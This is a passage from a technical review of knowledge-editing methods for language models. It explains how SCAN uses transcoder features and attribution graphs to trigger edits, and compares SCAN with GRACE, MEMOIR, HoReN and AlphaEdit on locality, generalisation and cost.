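Most of these stores grow with the number of edits, but they are small compared with the model. Each GRACE entry contains a key, a value and a radius. In a model with 4,096-number vectors between layers, an entry takes 8,193 numbers, so 10,000 entries take about 82 million, or around 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model. MEMOIR adds a matrix of fixed size, about 59 million numbers on Llama-3-8B, and a 14,336-bit mask for each edit. The masks for 15,000 edits take about 27 megabytes.

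The time per query depends on how the trigger searches. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that a small T5 model ran 1.32 times slower with GRACE. The slowdown stayed the same as the table grew to about 4,500 entries, because the hardware compares a prompt with all the keys at once. The relative slowdown should be smaller in a larger model, where the search is a smaller share of the computation. ALOE's computation grows in proportion to the number of edits. LightEdit runs a retriever and a second model before the main model starts, and the retrieved facts make the prompt longer.

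### Does the model know the edited fact?

Whether a model with an external store knows a new fact or merely has access to it seems to depend less on where the fact is stored than on what the model can do with it. Someone who knows a fact can recognise it in other words and draw conclusions from it. By that standard, these methods succeed only in part.

Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE changes each answer in isolation. If an edit changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested such implications on RippleEdits, a set of questions whose answers follow from edited facts. One edit moves the Academy Award for Best Picture to the Wassoulou Empire, a former West African state, so the model should then place the award in Africa. After 100 edits, GRACE got 1% of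 these implications right, WISE 10% and MEMOIR 20%. AlphaEdit, which has no trigger and changes the weights directly, shares the weakness, with 22% right.

EngramEdit shows that accuracy can depend heavily on whether the text names the fact. Cai and colleagues used MQuAKE, whose questions combine several edited facts, such as who is head of state of the country where the football coach Fernando Santos holds citizenship. The model got 9.5% of two-step questions right when it had to answer directly and 36.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first, compared with 12.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning can help because writing "United Kingdom" as an intermediate step can trigger the next edit. Accuracy still fell to 15.1% on four-step questions.

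The old fact also remains in the model. Cai and colleagues switched off the changes belonging to each fact, which involved fewer than five n-grams on average, and the model went back to favouring the old answer on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts where the edit had succeeded. This makes edits easy to undo, but it makes these methods unsuitable for removing private or dangerous information, because anyone who can disable the store can recover that information.

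## How SCAN finds the circuit for a fact and edits it

SCAN also leaves the model's own weights unchanged, storing its edits separately and applying them through a trigger. Unlike GRACE or MEMOIR, it ties each edit to features, which it picks by tracing how the model reached its old answer. To change Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, SCAN runs the model on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and traces which features led to "basketball". It then keeps a few hundred of those features and changes what they add to the model's activations.

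### Transcoders

A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to imitate one MLP layer. It takes the same input $h$ and has to reproduce the MLP's output, but it has many more units and uses few of them at a time. These units are its features:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h), \qquad \hat m = W_{dec}\,z$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of $W_{enc}$ is a feature's encoder vector, which determines the inputs that activate the feature. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Liu and colleagues give the training loss as

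$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(h),\, W_{dec}\,z\big) + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the mean squared error of the imitation. The second is the sum of the activations, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to avoid a problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a single activation vector from a few features, so it describes what the vector contains but not how an MLP computed it. Tracing a feature back through an MLP involves a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder replaces the MLP's whole computation, so researchers can trace influence directly from feature to feature.

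SCAN uses publicly available transcoders, one for each layer. Each transcoder has 16,384 features for Gemma2-2B and 163,840 for Qwen3-8B. The transcoders for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct come from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) and have 131,072 features each, about nine times the number of neurons in the MLP that each one approximates.

The hope that each feature stands for one concept is based on the idea of superposition. If an MLP's output on some prompt is the sum of three concept directions, a transcoder that has learned those directions can reproduce the output with three active features. A transcoder with other directions would usually need more features or stronger activations, and the penalty grows with both. Training should therefore favour decoder vectors that match the model's concept directions, although it is not guaranteed to find them.

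### The attribution graph

SCAN traces the old answer with an attribution graph, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed to show how a model gets from one prompt to one output token. SCAN's graph has four kinds of node:

- an embedding node for each token of the prompt
- a feature node for every active feature, at each layer and token position
- error nodes, which hold the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce
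- a logit node for the old object, here "basketball" (a logit is the score that the model converts into a token's probability)

Edges run from earlier layers to later ones, and never from a token back to a previous token. The score on an edge from $u$ to $v$ estimates how much $v$'s activation would fall if $u$ were switched off. Measuring this directly would mean rerunning the model for every pair of nodes, so SCAN multiplies a gradient by an activation instead:

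$$AS_{u\to v} \approx \frac{\partial M_v}{\partial z_u}\,z_u$$

Here $z_u$ is the activation of $u$ and $M_v$ is the activation of $v$. If $u$ has an activation of 2 and each unit of it raises $v$ by 0.25, the score is 0.5. Between two features, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial M_v}{\partial z_u} = (f^v_{enc})^T\,J\,f^u_{dec}$$

where $f^u_{dec}$ is the decoder vector of $u$, $f^v_{enc}$ is the encoder vector of $v$, and the matrix $J$ describes how the model carries a small change from one layer to the other. The score is therefore high when what $u$ writes, once it arrives at the later layer, resembles what $v$ responds to.

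A gradient describes the effect of small changes, and switching a feature off completely may not be a small change. Ameisen and colleagues handle this by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another's input exactly linear. But the resulting graph shows only what information attention moved between tokens, not why. When a model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how the model had picked 1945. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless". Recalling a fact also depends on attention, which has to move information from the subject to the last token.

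### From direct to total attribution

A feature can affect the answer directly and through other features. Take three nodes in successive layers: $u$, $w$ and the answer $v$. The direct effect of $u$ on $v$ is 0.1. There is also an indirect path, because $u$ affects $w$ with a score of 0.5 and $w$ affects $v$ with a score of 0.4. Scores multiply along a path and add up across paths, so the total effect of $u$ on $v$ is

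$$0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.3$$

Two thirds of the effect would be missing from the direct score alone.

For a whole graph, SCAN puts the direct scores in a matrix $A$, with a column for each source and a row for each target. In the order $u, w, v$, the example becomes

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0.5&0&0\\0.1&0.4&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0.2&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3 = 0$$

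Multiplying $A$ by itself adds up all the two-step paths, $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The total attribution matrix is the sum over every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In the example, $B$ has 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 in the bottom left corner.

The infinite sum has only a limited number of nonzero terms because every edge leads to a later layer, so the model's depth limits the length of a path. Gemma2-2B has 26 layers, which allows at most 27 steps from an embedding to the answer, and every higher power of $A$ is zero. Liu and colleagues prove the formula under the assumption that the norm of $A$ is below 1, but this assumption is unnecessary for a layered graph. Their algorithm avoids inverting the matrix by starting from $A$ and repeatedly computing $A_k = A\,A_{k-1} + A$, which adds paths one step longer each time.

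Ablations support using total influence. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, and total influence predicted the change in the model's output better than direct scores did. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. But predictions became much worse many layers later, and these tests used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers.

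The two methods treat negative scores differently. If the direct effect in the example were −0.2, the two routes would cancel and $u$ would appear to have no influence. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values and scaling each node's inputs to sum to 1. SCAN's formulas keep the signs, so features that suppress the old answer rank lowest and are pruned first.

### Pruning by cumulative share

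The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so SCAN prunes it. For each target node, it ranks the sources by total attribution, converts their scores to shares, and keeps the largest ones until the next would take the running total past a threshold. With shares of 50%, 25%, 15%, 6% and 4% and a threshold of 80%, SCAN keeps the first two sources. The third would take the total to 90%, so SCAN drops it and everything below it. It then removes nodes that no longer feed into any other node.

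SCAN uses thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges on Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B. These are also the defaults in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for building attribution graphs. For Llama3.1-8B, SCAN uses slightly looser thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99. Ameisen and colleagues, who used about 80% and 98%, call their choice arbitrary and say they made it by hand to keep graphs readable.

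The size of a circuit depends heavily on the choice of threshold. In a *Circuit Tracing* example where the model completes an acronym, the graph had 236 nodes at a threshold of 0.95 and 55 at 0.8. The parts that count as the circuit for a fact therefore change with the threshold, and a threshold that suits a person reading the graph may not suit a method for editing the model.

### Why SCAN keeps only features at the subject

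Many features in a pruned graph have little to do with the particular fact. Liu and colleagues compare two prompts whose correct answer is "Dutch": "The mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes is" and "Arend Lijphart is a native speaker of". Both activate feature 13366 in layer 19 and feature 410 in layer 24. They interpret a feature by the output tokens its decoder vector promotes most. These include "Spanish", "English" and "Arabic" for feature 13366, and "Korean", "Japanese" and "Russian" for feature 410. Both features evidently represent languages in general, so changing them to edit Stieltjes's mother tongue would also affect Lijphart's.

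Neither feature is active in the subject's name, so SCAN keeps only features active at the subject's last token ("Jordan" in "Michael Jordan").

The selected features also serve as the trigger, so rephrasings of a fact should share them and other facts should not. SCAN measures the overlap between the stored set $S$ and the set $T$ from a new prompt with the Jaccard score:

$$J = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

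SCAN scores the overlap between an edit's features and a prompt's by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. It applies the edit if the score is above 0.25. Suppose an edit has the features {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. A rephrasing with {3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8} has four of the eight combined features in common with it and scores 0.5, so SCAN would apply the edit. An unrelated prompt with {6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11} has only one of eleven in common and scores 0.09, so SCAN would not. For two sets of equal size, a score of 0.25 means that they share 40% of their features, the same proportion as MEMOIR requires.

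Liu and colleagues tested several ways of selecting features on 1,000 CounterFact facts. The table gives the average Jaccard score between the edit prompt and another prompt, and how often the threshold led to the right decision.

| Model | Features compared | Score, rephrasing | Correctly accepted | Score, neighbouring fact | Correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Whole pruned graph | 0.258 | 42.1% | 0.297 | 40.9% |
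| | Active at subject's last token | 0.594 | 99.2% | 0.162 | 93.1% |
| | Not active at prompt's last token | 0.346 | 68.9% | 0.151 | 88.0% |
| | Both conditions | 0.574 | 97.8% | 0.094 | 95.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | Whole pruned graph | 0.251 | 41.4% | 0.300 | 40.4% |
| | Active at subject's last token | 0.509 | 93.8% | 0.153 | 92.1% |
| | Not active at prompt's last token | 0.312 | 57.3% | 0.160 | 86.1% |
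| | Both conditions | 0.491 | 92.6% | 0.118 | 93.8% |

The whole circuit does not work as a trigger. On average it overlaps more with the circuits for neighbouring facts than with those for rephrasings of the same fact, and it gives the wrong decision more often than chance. About half of its nodes are at the prompt's last token, where the model assembles its answer, and these are similar for any question about someone's language. Only about a quarter are at the subject's last token. SCAN tells facts apart using this quarter, so it depends at least as much on knowing where the subject is as on tracing the circuit.

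After 1,000 edits on CounterFact, SCAN's locality is 93.0% on Qwen3-8B and 92.0% on Gemma2-2B, almost equal to the share of neighbouring facts that its trigger correctly rejects. Most locality failures therefore probably occur when a neighbouring fact activates the one edit it resembles. Storing the other 999 edits seems to have added few false matches.

SCAN's trigger may not distinguish between two facts about the same subject, and CounterFact does not test this because all its neighbouring facts have different subjects. As with ROME's keys, the activations at "Jordan" are the same whether the prompt goes on to his sport or his birthplace. The graphs for the two facts can still differ after pruning because they trace different answers, but pruning selects from the same active features in both cases. If the graphs overlap enough, a question about Jordan's birthplace will activate the edit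 about his sport.

### Writing the new answer

Once SCAN has chosen the features, it changes their decoder vectors and leaves their encoder vectors alone, so the same inputs still activate them. Gradient descent adjusts the decoder vectors for 50 steps to make the new object more likely:

$$\min_{\hat W_{dec}}\; -\log P(o^* \mid x)$$

On a prompt that sets off the trigger, SCAN adds the difference between the edited and original decoder vectors to the model's activations:

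$$\Delta h = \sum_u z_u\,\big(\hat f^u_{dec} - f^u_{dec}\big)$$

Suppose a feature has the decoder vector $(0.5, 0)$ and the edit changes it to $(0.5, 0.3)$. If the feature's activation is 2, SCAN adds $(0, 0.6)$. On a rephrasing that activates the feature at 1.5, it adds $(0, 0.45)$, and if the feature is inactive, it adds nothing.

Adding only the difference keeps the transcoder's reconstruction error out of the output, because the model's real MLP still runs. Replacing the MLP with an edited transcoder would add that error to the output for every prompt, including those unrelated to an edit.

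SCAN's objective has no term for protecting other facts, unlike those of ROME and MEMIT. SCAN relies on the trigger for that protection. According to the SCAN paper, the edited decoder vectors are saved during a sequence of edits, and SCAN applies those belonging to the matched fact. If each edit has its own copies, then, as in GRACE, later edits cannot overwrite earlier ones.

SCAN uses features from all layers, with settings of 200 per edit on Gemma2-2B, 300 on Qwen3-8B and 450 on Llama3.1-8B. These are tiny fractions of the available features, such as 0.05% of about 426,000 on Gemma2-2B. A single fact probably needs this many partly because transcoders trained on separate layers represent the same concept repeatedly. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from such transcoders included a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen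 features.

SCAN edits only a few features, but the vector it adds at each layer is generally dense. On Gemma2-2B, it edits 200 features over 26 layers, or about eight per layer. On any one prompt, the changes to a layer's features add up to a single vector. Storing these vectors directly would have the same effect on the original prompt. The individual features matter only on other prompts, where their activations differ and so add up to different vectors.

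### The cost of a graph for every prompt

To check whether an edit applies to a new prompt, SCAN needs the prompt's selected features, which come from the prompt's attribution graph. It therefore has to build the graph even when no edit applies.

Building the graph takes far more computation than the lookups in GRACE or MEMOIR. An unedited model predicts the next token with one forward pass, but building a graph takes a backward pass for each target node, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. SCAN caps the graph at 8,192 nodes, which would take up to 32 large backward passes per prompt at *circuit-tracer*'s default of 256 nodes per batch. Large graphs also strain memory, which is partly why *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limited its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features.

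The transcoders are also large. Llama3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each layer's transcoder has 131,072 features, each with an encoder and a decoder vector of 4,096 numbers. That comes to about 34 billion numbers, more than four times as many as the model has parameters. If each edit stores 450 decoder vectors in full, it adds 1.8 million numbers, and 3,000 edits add 5.5 billion. The SCAN paper reports no running times or memory use.

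SCAN also requires the position of the subject's last token. CounterFact marks the subject in every record, but ordinary questions have no such marking, and the SCAN paper does not explain how to find the subject in them. If the subject is known, the features active at its last token could serve as a trigger that takes less computation, because a forward pass provides them without a graph. Comparing that trigger with SCAN's would show whether the graph is worth the extra computation.

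### What the transcoder leaves out

Error nodes hold whatever a transcoder fails to reproduce. They feed into later nodes but have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. SCAN also cannot edit them, because they contain no features.

The missing part can be large. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence on an answer they could trace back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. For one representative prompt, the share was 61% with cross-layer transcoders and 37% with per-layer transcoders, the kind that SCAN uses. A more lenient measure that gives credit for partly explained nodes produced 80% and 78%. These figures come from an 18-layer research model and may not apply to SCAN's transcoders, but a SCAN circuit could still omit much of how the model recalls a fact.

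A low overall error does not rule this out. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a few enormous values can put nearly all the variance of a model's activations along one direction. Their sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in the other directions, which carry most of the content.

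### Doubts about the features themselves

Delisle and Tan also trained sparse autoencoders repeatedly on the same model from different random starting points. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no counterpart in another. This inconsistency is a problem for any method that ranks features by importance, but it may affect SCAN less. The cause was again the dominant direction, which each run rebuilt from different features. Adding a penalty like the one in SCAN's transcoder loss raised the share of recurring features among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. Gemma-2-2B showed little of this inconsistency even without the penalty.

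An attribution graph includes only features that are active before any intervention, so it misses those that the intervention activates. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) zeroed single features in small Pythia models, using autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the most active features. In 74% to 89% of cases, the set of active features in the next layer changed. Features that became active or inactive accounted for most of the change with these autoencoders, but only 5% with autoencoders that use a ReLU, as SCAN's formula does. In the one task Li tested, correcting the graph for the new set of active features made its predictions of the model's output worse.

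*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features were copies of single MLP neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In late layers, these copies accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. Editing such a feature is close to editing one neuron, which feature-level editing is supposed to improve on. The remaining features varied more between training runs, and their effects did not match how the real MLP responds to small changes in its input.

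SCAN's features at the subject's last token are mostly in early layers, where copies of neurons are less common, so these features are more likely to vary from run to run. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders do much better than neurons on specific two-word phrases. The chosen transcoder feature responded to its target phrase in 75.6% of 1,500 cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Many subjects are names of two or more words, which favours using transcoders for SCAN.

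Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether training finds the true features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Three of four kinds of autoencoder recovered 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%, although all four explained 71% of the variance. Almost all the directions they recovered were common ones. Features specific to one fact, such as one for Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, would be extremely rare in ordinary text, so training is most likely to miss them. A subject may instead activate a distinctive combination of broader features.

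Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of targeted changes to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited features are concepts the model uses. The experiments used sparse autoencoders, and nobody has shown that transcoders behave the same way.

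SCAN can work even if these doubts are justified. It uses one fixed set of transcoders, so it does not matter that another training run would produce different features. It needs features that recur across rephrasings, differ between facts and can change the answer, and the overlap test measures the first two properties directly. The doubts count against Liu and colleagues' explanation that edits spare other knowledge because each feature holds a single concept. Running SCAN with ordinary neurons, or with transcoders whose decoder vectors stay near random values, would test that explanation. If these versions preserved locality and general ability equally well, the trigger would be the main reason SCAN preserves them.

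## Whether SCAN keeps benchmark performance stable

Models edited with SCAN kept their benchmark scores through 3,000 edits, according to the SCAN paper. Because SCAN is sparse, circuit-based and triggered, this result alone does not show which of these three properties protected the models.

The SCAN paper tests its method on Gemma2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B. It measures editing scores using 1,000 sequential edits from each of CounterFact, zsRE and WikiFactDiff. It measures general ability on ARC, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MMLU, OpenBookQA and SciQ, with up to 3,000 edits. The paper compares SCAN with fine-tuning, RECT, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, GRACE and MELO.

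### Editing scores after 1,000 edits

The table gives efficacy, generalisation and locality on CounterFact, in that order, under the strict top-answer rule.

| Method | Gemma2-2B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 100 / 89.28 / 91.97 | 100 / 98.25 / 92.95 | 100 / 86.70 / 95.10 |
| AlphaEdit | 55.38 / 18.35 / 32.63 | 91.90 / 25.90 / 74.50 | 97.65 / 39.55 / 45.85 |
| MEMIT | 5.00 / 2.80 / 4.40 | 9.30 / 5.40 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.60 |
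| GRACE | 100 / 0.37 / 99.80 | 100 / 0.65 / 99.98 | 100 / 1.00 / 99.80 |
| MELO | 69.92 / 42.02 / 45.57 | 88.00 / 32.45 / 64.55 | 90.05 / 59.70 / 48.05 |

SCAN has the best harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and locality on every model and dataset. Its efficacy is 100% on zsRE and WikiFactDiff, and its generalisation is 91% to 98% on zsRE and 87% to 93% on WikiFactDiff. Locality is nearly perfect on zsRE, whose unrelated questions are easy to tell apart from the edits. It is only about 90% on WikiFactDiff, where GRACE and MELO do better.

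SCAN's perfect efficacy is less impressive than it looks, because the test prompt is the same one used for the edit. Its features exactly match the ones SCAN stored, so the trigger fires. The score therefore shows only that gradient descent found decoder vectors that produce the new answer, and that later edits did not overwrite them. GRACE also scores 100% here, for much the same reason.

SCAN improves on GRACE mainly in generalisation. GRACE was weak on rephrased prompts in the MEMOIR tests, in Liu and colleagues' *Geometry-Aware* paper and in *LadderEdit* (2026). In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), GRACE recalled 91.1% of facts when it had stored the test prompts themselves and 2.0% when it had not, the same as the unedited model.

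MELO's trigger activates on more rephrasings, but its generalisation is still 14 to 66 points below SCAN's across the nine comparisons. SCAN's trigger is therefore much better than either method's, which is a strength whatever role the circuit plays.

### Benchmark scores through 3,000 edits

The SCAN paper presents its benchmark results as curves, without a table of scores. It reports that SCAN maintained the model's existing ability up to 3,000 edits, while accuracy with RECT and MEMIT fell towards zero after 2,000. Guessing on MMLU would score well above zero, which suggests that the collapsed models no longer produced valid answers.

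A trigger that stays off on benchmark questions would keep these curves flat even without sparsity. *In-Cell Learning* reports an example with GRACE, which uses neither a circuit nor sparse edits. With GRACE attached, Qwen3-1.7B matched the unedited model's score on WikiText, a test of predicting ordinary text, to sixteen digits.

The SCAN paper's tables of editing scores stop at 1,000 edits, so they do not show how many of the 3,000 edits still worked when the team ran the last benchmarks. Most probably did, because the edits are stored separately, but as the store grows, a rephrased prompt has more wrong edits it could match.

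### How closely the scores follow the trigger

The trigger's accuracy on CounterFact is very close to SCAN's editing scores, though the SCAN paper does not compare the two.

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger accepts a rephrasing | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| SCAN's generalisation | 98.25% | 89.28% |
| Trigger rejects a neighbouring fact | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| SCAN's locality | 92.95% | 91.97% |

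When the trigger rejects a rephrasing, the unedited model answers it, and that model will almost never give the false answer the edit is meant to produce. Generalisation is therefore roughly the share of rephrasings the trigger accepts multiplied by the share of those on which the edit works. Dividing generalisation by the acceptance rate gives an edit success rate on accepted rephrasings of about 99% for Qwen3-8B and 95% for Gemma2-2B. On Gemma2-2B, rejected rephrasings lower generalisation by 6.2 points and failed edits lower it by about 4.5.

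Locality follows the trigger even more closely. On Qwen3-8B, the trigger wrongly accepts 6.9% of neighbouring facts, and the top answer changes on 7.05% of all neighbouring facts. The figures for Gemma2-2B are 7.9% and 8.03%. Nearly every false firing seems to change the answer, so the sparse edits offer little visible protection once the trigger has accepted a prompt. If each feature held a single concept, false firings should often do no harm, because an edit might change a feature that matters for Stieltjes's mother tongue but not for Lijphart's.

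This inference is based on two models and one dataset. The trigger's accuracy comes from comparing an edit with its own neighbouring prompts, whereas the locality test ran with 1,000 edits in the store. Some locality failures could come from other edits, which would mean that some false firings were harmless. Still, the two results match closely enough that the trigger can explain almost all of SCAN's locality without any contribution from the circuit.

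### Searching for an edit on a benchmark question

SCAN's need for a known subject is a particular problem on benchmarks. A GSM8K problem about apples and buses has no obvious subject, and an MMLU question can mention several people and places. The meaning of the flat curves depends on how SCAN searched its store on these prompts, which the SCAN paper does not explain:

- If the test supplied no subject and SCAN therefore skipped the search, the edits could not affect the benchmarks. The curves would be flat by construction.
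- If SCAN compared whole circuits, which separate facts poorly, false firing could have been common, although benchmark questions resemble the edits much less than neighbouring facts do.
- If SCAN treated every token as a possible subject, a 100-token question and 3,000 edits would require 300,000 comparisons. To keep false firing to 1% of questions, each comparison could be wrong only about once in 30 million, assuming that errors are independent.

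Stable scores in the last case would suggest that the trigger works well, but they would not rule out occasional false firing. Suppose a model answers 60% of MMLU questions correctly and a false firing makes any correct answer wrong. False firings on a random 5% of the questions would lower the score by about 3 points, which is easy to miss on a plotted curve.

GSM8K requires a model to write out several steps, and SCAN could run its trigger once for the question or again at every new token. Running it at every token would mean building a new attribution graph each time, and would give the trigger many more chances to fire. Counting how often the trigger fired on each benchmark would show whether, and how much, the curves test the edits.

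### A similar result without a circuit

HoReN comes closest to testing whether a triggered method needs a circuit. It stores one key and one dense value vector per edit at a single MLP layer, and it uses neither transcoders nor attribution graphs. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) describe it as a descendant of GRACE, from which it differs in how it matches prompts to stored edits.

To build a key, HoReN averages the layer's vectors over roughly the last 60% of the prompt's tokens and scales the result to length 1. It builds a query $q$ from a new prompt in the same way, then moves it slightly towards the stored keys $K$:

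$$q \leftarrow \mathrm{normalise}(0.9\,q + 0.1\,q_{new}), \qquad q_{new} = \mathrm{normalise}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(20\,qK^T)\,K\big)$$

The softmax gives the most weight to the keys nearest the query. HoReN then applies the closest edit if the cosine similarity between its key and the query exceeds a threshold (0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B). If a rephrasing has a similarity of 0.82 to the right key, and the softmax gives that key nearly all the weight, the step raises the similarity to about 0.852, so the edit now applies. An unrelated query is about equally far from all the keys, so the step should not move it towards any particular key.

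Fang and colleagues tested each part of this rule on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 zsRE edits. Generalisation was 7% with GRACE's matching rule. It rose to 33% when they scaled the vectors to length 1 and matched by cosine, and to 93% when they added the step towards the stored keys. Efficacy and locality hardly changed. GRACE's failure on rephrasings therefore came from its matching rule.

After 1,000 edits on zsRE, HoReN's scores are close to SCAN's with similar versions of Llama 3.1.

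| Method | Source | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | SCAN paper | 100 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| HoReN | Fang and colleagues | 99 | 93 | 99 |
| GRACE | SCAN paper | 99.9 | 27.4 | 100 |
| GRACE | Fang and colleagues | 99 | 5 | 100 |
| AlphaEdit | SCAN paper | 94.5 | 82.4 | 78.1 |
| AlphaEdit | Fang and colleagues | 97 | 92 | 74 |

The two papers probably use different scoring rules. GRACE rarely activates on rephrased prompts, so its generalisation score should be close to the unedited model's. That score is 27% in one paper and 5% in the other, which suggests that Fang and colleagues used the stricter rule. The two-point difference between SCAN and HoReN therefore means little, but HoReN clearly reaches the same range without using a circuit.

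HoReN also remained effective over a much longer sequence of 50,000 zsRE edits, with efficacy still above 99% and generalisation above 91%, though locality fell to 89%. Its stored values take about 4.1 million numbers per 1,000 edits, not counting the keys, while SCAN could need about 1.8 billion on Llama3.1-8B.

HoReN does worse at telling apart two facts about the same subject, which may be difficult for SCAN too. In WikiBigEdit, the locality questions are about the same subjects as the edits, and HoReN's locality after 1,000 edits was only 65%. The SCAN paper does not include this test.

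### Comparisons that would isolate the circuit

HoReN differs from SCAN in its trigger as well as in its edits, so it cannot replace a controlled experiment. Three variants of SCAN would separate its parts:

- **Random features with the same trigger.** SCAN would keep its usual features for recognising prompts but write the new answer through other features, drawn at random from those active at the subject.
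- **The same circuit with no trigger.** Every changed decoder vector would act whenever its feature was active.
- **A dense edit with the same trigger.** SCAN would add one freely chosen vector at one layer whenever the trigger fired.

Random features might do surprisingly well, because gradient descent can produce any change at a layer on the edit prompt by altering the decoder vector of just one active feature.

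Friedman and Song (2026) ran a control of this kind for a different purpose in *Circuit-Diff*. They edited facts in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT and used the same cross-layer transcoder to build attribution graphs before and after each edit. They then selected features that the edit activated or deactivated, scaled them up or down in the unedited model, and compared the effect with that of scaling the same number of random features.

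Across 24 CounterFact edits, the selected features changed the target answer's score substantially more than random features did. They also raised the new answer's score more than features ranked by influence, the kind of measure SCAN uses. With the top 5% of features, the score rose by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the influence ranking. The two methods lowered the old answer's score about equally (42.4 against 41.3).

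So attribution graphs can identify features that matter more than random ones. But Friedman and Song changed only how strongly existing features fired, whereas SCAN retrains what each feature writes, so a randomly chosen feature can learn to produce the new answer. Their result makes the missing control more interesting but doesn't show how it would turn out.

Removing the trigger would probably be much more damaging. On Gemma2-2B, SCAN changes 200 features per edit, so 3,000 edits involve 600,000 feature changes, but the transcoders have only about 426,000 features. Many edits would have to change the same features, and together they could alter a large part of the transcoders. On Llama3.1-8B, 1.35 million changes are spread over 4.2 million features, but edits would still overlap because the chosen features are concentrated in the layers that represent subjects. Switching off the matching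 step lowered locality by 32 points in MEMOIR, whose sparse edits also share columns.

Existing methods could have served as partial controls, but the SCAN paper does not test them. NSE and NMKE, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2025, make sparse weight changes with no trigger. MEMOIR combines sparsity with a trigger but does not use a circuit. ENCORE, UltraEdit and REVIVE make dense weight changes that hold up well beyond 3,000 edits. RECT is the only sparse method the paper compares with SCAN, and it is one of the weakest in the comparison.

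### Settings of the baselines

The SCAN team says it used the best-performing configuration of each method, following recommendations from EasyEdit, a software library for knowledge editing. But some of the settings it lists for AlphaEdit are far from the published ones. The table compares them with the Llama 3 configuration in *AlphaEdit* (Fang et al., 2024).

| AlphaEdit setting | Published, Llama 3 | SCAN paper, Llama 3.1 |
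|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the search for a target value | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Steps in that search | 25 | 25 |
| Weight decay | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Wikipedia samples | 100,000 | 3,000 |

A learning rate 100 times smaller, with the same number of steps, should produce smaller value changes and so weaker edits. The zsRE results are consistent with this, since AlphaEdit's generalisation is 10 points lower and its locality 4 points higher in the SCAN paper than in Fang and colleagues' test. The smaller Wikipedia sample gives a rougher estimate of which directions to protect, but it did not obviously reduce locality.

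Better settings may not be enough to make AlphaEdit work on every model. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced its editing scores on the original three models but found that its advantage did not carry over consistently to newer ones. They attribute this to architectural assumptions in locate-then-edit methods. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* reports near-zero scores for AlphaEdit in sequential editing on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral under every setting tested. AlphaEdit's 55% efficacy on Gemma2-2B may therefore be due to the model as much as the settings.

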